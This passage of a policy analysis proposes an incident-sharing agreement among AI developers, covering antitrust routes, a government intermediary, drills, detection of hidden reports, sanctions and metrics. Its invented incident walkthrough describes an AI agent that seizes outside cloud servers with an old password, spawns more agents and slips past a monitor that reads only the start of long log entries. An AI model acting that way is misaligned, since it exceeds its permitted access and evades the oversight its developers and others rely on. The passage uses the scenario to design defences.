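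The joint-venture law could also cover delays if Congress amended it. Felstead proposes letting companies restrict output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, through a transparent process with a time limit and a review. This would be narrower than a general permission to slow down, though courts would still have to decide whether a given danger justified the delay. Alternatively, the Defense Production Act lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives the companies involved a defence against antitrust claims. It is unclear how well AI incidents would fit a law written for that purpose.

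With **a government-run intermediary**, each developer would report to an agency such as CAISI, which would remove competitively sensitive information before warning other companies. Developers would not have to discuss unreleased models with each other, and officials would have no commercial reason to favour a slowdown. The agency could also serve startups that do not belong to an industry body.

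Routing messages through an agency would not make every arrangement legal. A court could still find an agreement between companies that used the agency to pass on promises about release dates. Companies could send urgent warnings about an escaped AI agent directly to rivals, since such warnings carry little antitrust risk. The agency would be most useful for messages about hazardous capabilities in unreleased models, where the legal risk and the loss of secrets are greatest.

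Developers can set up a channel for the safer exchanges without waiting for Congress. They could sign an agreement that excludes commercial information and leaves release decisions to each company, then notify the agencies under the joint-venture law. They could request a review letter before adding reports on unreleased capabilities. If the Justice Department declined to give an opinion, they could leave those reports out and keep the rest of the agreement.

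## Running the agreement and judging whether it works

Most of the work of an incidents agreement comes after companies sign it. Their staff have to send warnings, act on the ones they receive and practise between emergencies. The companies also need ways to tell whether a rival is withholding warnings and whether the warnings prevent incidents.

### One incident from the first alarm to the yearly review

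In this invented example, six developers (A to F) have signed an agreement with the sample trigger clause. A, B, D and E use a program called Monitor Y to watch what their AI agents do.

**The first alarm.** At 02:10 on a Saturday, an alert shows unusual traffic leaving Developer A's network. The engineer on call finds that an AI agent doing routine software work has used a password from an old file to take over servers at an outside cloud company. The agent has started more agents there, and A cannot confirm that they have stopped, so this is a Level 1 incident. The engineer cuts off the first agent, saves the logs and calls the duty officer.

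The duty officer alone decides whether to send a notice. Managers and lawyers can add to it later but cannot stop it. The likely failure is a long argument about whether the event qualifies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France had no agreed thresholds and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Companies may do no better, since *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. This failure shows up as a long gap between the first entry in A's incident log and its first message to the others.

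**The first hour.** At 02:40 the duty officer sends a short first notice, like the sample, to the other five companies. The officer also phones the cloud company, because compute providers can cut off the hardware a runaway model needs, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. People at B, C, D and E reply within 15 minutes. F's mailbox sends an automatic reply, so A phones F's backup officer, who answers at 03:05. An hour after the alarm, A has confirmed that the agents are its own and that a person at every company has read the notice, but nobody knows the cause yet.

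The likely failure is that a message arrives but nobody who can act on it sees it. The signs are an acknowledgement that doesn't name a person and a log search that starts hours after the message arrives.

**Telling the government.** The duty officer sends the same notice to CAISI, A's contact in the US government, at 02:40. Ortega describes a hypothetical case in which a company phones a government agency six hours after discovering that someone has used its model to attack an electricity grid. A has already written its notice, so it gains nothing by waiting that long.

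The government mainly needs to know whose agents these are. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which players advised the US president during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so a prompt admission from the developer could prevent a serious mistake. If some of the servers were in China, US officials would have to tell Beijing too, probably through an embassy until the planned incident channel opens.

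The likely failure is that officials find out late, or find out only what the developer chooses to tell them, as happened in the European exercises. One sign of this is that officials ask developer A for facts that its rivals already have.

By 11:00 on the first day, the cloud company has shut down the servers, and A sends an update explaining that Monitor Y reads only the first part of very long log entries and that the agent's commands came after that point. Each recipient must reply that it found something similar, found nothing or could not search. B discovers that one of its own agents did the same thing three weeks earlier. D replies that it found nothing, but it has searched only the past week. This step is likely to fail through careless searches like D's, and a reply that omits the dates and systems searched is a sign of one.

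**The first week.** A sends a fuller notice with the confirmed cause, and Monitor Y's supplier releases a fix. The intermediary turns the incident into a harmless test that every company can run on its own monitoring. The test is a long log entry with a marked command at the end. This approach adapts Ortega's idea of having a government agency build tests from an incident and require developers to run them. B and E pass. D says it has installed the fix but never sends a test result. Companies tend to lose interest once the emergency is over, and missed updates and untested fixes are signs of this.

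In the following months, A's staff hold a blameless review, which looks for causes without punishing the people who describe them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that this encourages the people closest to the incident to be honest. If the review fails, it will probably be because it stops at one person's mistake. The sign would be recommendations to retrain an engineer without changing any system. Five months later, one of D's agents evades Monitor Y in the same way, and D reports it on time.

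**The yearly review.** Engineers from the six companies go through every notice from the past year. They ask when each event began, when the company noticed it, when it warned the others and what the recipients did. They ask A why a network alert caught its agent when Monitor Y did not, and they ask D why it searched only one week of logs. They learn that D's duty officer had no access to older logs, so D grants that access and the other companies check their own arrangements. The engineers also ask whether anyone knows of an unreported event and whether the trigger clause needs new wording.

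A review can easily turn into a series of polite presentations. The sign of this is that the minutes record no changes with a name and a deadline attached.

### Keeping the channel in working order

**Duty officers.** Each company should name its duty officers and give them access to logs and authority to send a first notice. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. The officers can be the security staff who already deal with hackers, since the Frontier Model Forum recommends building on existing teams.

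**Test messages.** The intermediary can send a test message at a random hour and require a person to reply with a fact from it. Monthly tests may be too rare. If the staff at a company's desk miss one message in ten, a year of monthly tests has a 72% chance of catching at least one miss, compared with more than 99% for weekly tests.

**Exercises.** *AI Security Priorities* notes that existing models of incident response do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI. It recommends exercises on scenarios such as model theft or a compromised training process, along with tested instructions for each kind of organisation involved. RAND has developed a format in which 10 to 16 people work through a crisis in two hours without preparing. Girven, whose team runs these exercises, reported in October 2025 that the team had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios.

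Most of the published exercises test what governments would do. AI companies also hold exercises, and *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes their preparations for a worst case. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. These rehearsals may help a company survive the aftermath, but they do not appear to include practice in warning a rival.

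An exercise for an incidents agreement should put several companies in separate rooms and give only one of them the first facts. These should be ambiguous, as in the exercise from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, where players received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory. The organisers can then measure how long the company takes to warn the others and whether they respond appropriately.

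Players have no real secrets to lose, so exercises probably make companies look more open than they are. Organisers could partly correct for this by giving the sender a fictional secret and taking away points if the other teams guess it.

Technical staff should run the confidential yearly review because they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. An antitrust lawyer should attend but not lead it. Companies should send their questions a month ahead, and the minutes should record decisions without attributing remarks to anyone.

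**Quarrels.** AI developers sue each other, poach each other's staff and accuse each other of copying. A clause could keep the meetings going anyway, as the two navies did with the INCSEA reviews:

> The parties meet in the second week of March each year. A party may postpone the meeting once, by up to 30 days, but may not cancel it. If a party stays away, the others meet without it and send it their questions, which it must answer in writing within 30 days. No dispute on another subject, including a lawsuit between parties, suspends the duty to send, acknowledge or act on a notice.

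The intermediary should host the meeting, so that no company has to invite a rival it is angry with. Governments could use a host in a third country for the same reason.

### Finding withheld reports

A company that hides an incident has to keep several groups of people from revealing it, and an agreement can make this harder.

**Outside evaluators** see the most if they work inside the company. Ortega notes that after the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear regulator stationed at least two of its staff at every plant. An AI developer could let an independent evaluator read its incident log and compare a random sample of entries with the notices it sent. Somani and colleagues point out that detection currently relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Even a resident evaluator would miss an incident that staff never logged.

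**Whistleblowers** can reveal such incidents. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and protections for developers' employees. The agreement itself could require each company to let its staff contact the intermediary in confidence, whatever their employment contracts say. An employee may know only part of the story, so the intermediary should ask the company about the event before telling anyone else. In a small team, that question alone could identify the employee, so a ban on retaliation is essential.

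**Affected third parties** may notice a break-in or a strange message without knowing which AI system was responsible, so they need an obvious place to report it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim note that some developers give users no way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened. They describe how US pesticide safety draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, each of which may know of cases the others missed. An AI intermediary could likewise take reports from cloud companies, website owners and security researchers, and ask all six developers whether an unexplained agent is theirs.

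**Reports to regulators** are the simplest check, but at present nobody may be able to make it. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. The agreement could require each company to tell the intermediary the date and category of every report it files with a regulator. The intermediary could then see which reports had no matching notice. It should not send the notices to regulators for the same comparison, because companies would then share less. The check would catch few near misses, since current laws mostly do not cover them.

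Suppose evaluators and third parties would each reveal a withheld report 10% of the time, and whistleblowers and regulators' records would each do so 5% of the time. If these chances are independent, the chance of discovery is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 27%. In the disclosure model, that is high enough to keep a fairly patient developer honest about a warning it loses little by sharing, but much too low for a developer that expects the race to end soon.

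### What members can do short of expulsion

Expelling a company would cut it off from warnings it needs, and an accident there could still hurt everyone. The parties should therefore agree on smaller steps in advance:

1. The intermediary asks the company about the event in private. If the company sends the missing notice within 14 days, nothing more happens.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, an independent evaluator examines the relevant logs at the company's expense.
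3. If the evaluator finds that the company knowingly withheld a report, the company pays a penalty and one of its senior executives explains the failure to the other parties.
4. After a second finding, the company receives only urgent warnings and remedies for a year, without the technical details that others receive.
5. If it still does not comply, the intermediary announces publicly that the company is in breach.

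The penalty for hiding an incident has to reflect the chance of getting away with it. If hiding one saves a company $2 million and the chance of discovery is 27%, a penalty below about $7.4 million would still leave hiding it profitable on average. The penalty should apply only to hiding an incident, not to having one. The money should go to the intermediary's running costs, because rivals who received it would profit from accusing each other.

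The prospect of losing access to incident details could deter violations. Wei and Heim report that outside parties join US air accident investigations partly to get information about the accident. But the leading company may not value its rivals' details much, so the penalty and the public announcement matter more for it. An independent panel should decide when to apply these sanctions, using written criteria, because competitors that jointly punish a rival risk an antitrust complaint.

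### What counts as success

The number of reports is a poor measure of whether the agreement works because it depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them the companies report. Suppose companies report 20% of 50 incidents in the first year and 60% of 40 incidents in the second. Reports rise from 10 to 24 even though incidents fall. A newspaper might call this a surge in AI accidents, and an intermediary that fears such headlines might be tempted to discourage reports.

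The companies can estimate their reporting rate from incidents that outsiders find independently. If outsiders find ten incidents in the first year and the companies had already reported two of them, the reporting rate is about 20%, and that year's 10 reports imply about 50 incidents. If the companies had already reported six of the ten found in the second year, the rate is about 60%, and that year's 24 reports imply about 40 incidents.

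Samples this small give imprecise estimates. Six out of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so an apparent improvement from 20% to 60% might be partly luck. The estimate is probably also too high, because outsiders mostly find incidents with victims, which companies have more reason to report. Even so, the estimate is better than counting reports alone.

Other measures track what the warnings accomplish. The thresholds below are judgements, since there are no published results from agreements of this kind to compare them with.

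| Measure | How to calculate it | How a company could cheat | Failure in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to warn | Median time from first reasonable suspicion to first notice | Record the suspicion late | Over 24 hours at Level 1 or 72 hours at Level 2 |
| Repeats | Share of exposed recipients that suffer the same failure more than 30 days after a warning | Call the repeat a new kind of failure | No lower than in the first year, unless already below 10% |
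| Fixes | Share of exposed recipients that pass the intermediary's test within 30 days | Deny being exposed | Below 50% |
| Openness | Share of incidents found by outsiders that the company had already reported | Pay victims to stay silent | Below 50% |
| Readiness | Share of test messages that a person answers within 15 minutes | Learn the test times | Below 90% |

In the invented incident, A took 30 minutes to send its warning. Three recipients used Monitor Y, and two passed the test, so the fix rate was 67%. D had a later incident, so the repeat rate was 33%. B's incident does not count as a repeat because it happened before the warning.

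The most important measures are repeats and openness, because a company can send fast, polished notices about trivial events while hiding serious ones, and recipients can acknowledge every notice without fixing anything. The agreement should count as a failure after two years if either measure misses its threshold, or if any company knowingly hid a Level 1 incident that the others learned about from the press. Missing any other threshold would be a reason to repair the agreement.

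Any improvement might come from monitoring tools getting better everywhere rather than from the agreement, so it would help to compare members with developers outside it. If both groups fix the same flaw equally fast, the private warnings probably add little to the public ones. There may also be too few serious incidents to judge by. If Level 1 events happen once a year on average, there is about a 14% chance of none in two years, in which case the parties would have to rely on test messages and exercises.

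Outsiders can't judge any of this unless the parties publish figures, and the Frontier Model Forum has not published any. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the Forum's agreement is implemented and used. A yearly page with the five measures, combined for all members, would not reveal any company's secrets. An independent evaluator should check the figures first, because otherwise the members would be grading themselves.

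A channel between governments would carry far fewer messages, so a different standard makes sense. Two years after it opens, the channel has failed if either government has left test messages unanswered for a month, cancelled a yearly review, or let the other learn from the press about an incident it knew was affecting the other's territory.

If an agreement between companies fails, the companies should still keep the emergency line, because it costs little to run and might still work once. But the failure would be strong evidence that voluntary promises are not enough, and governments should then legally require developers to warn each other.
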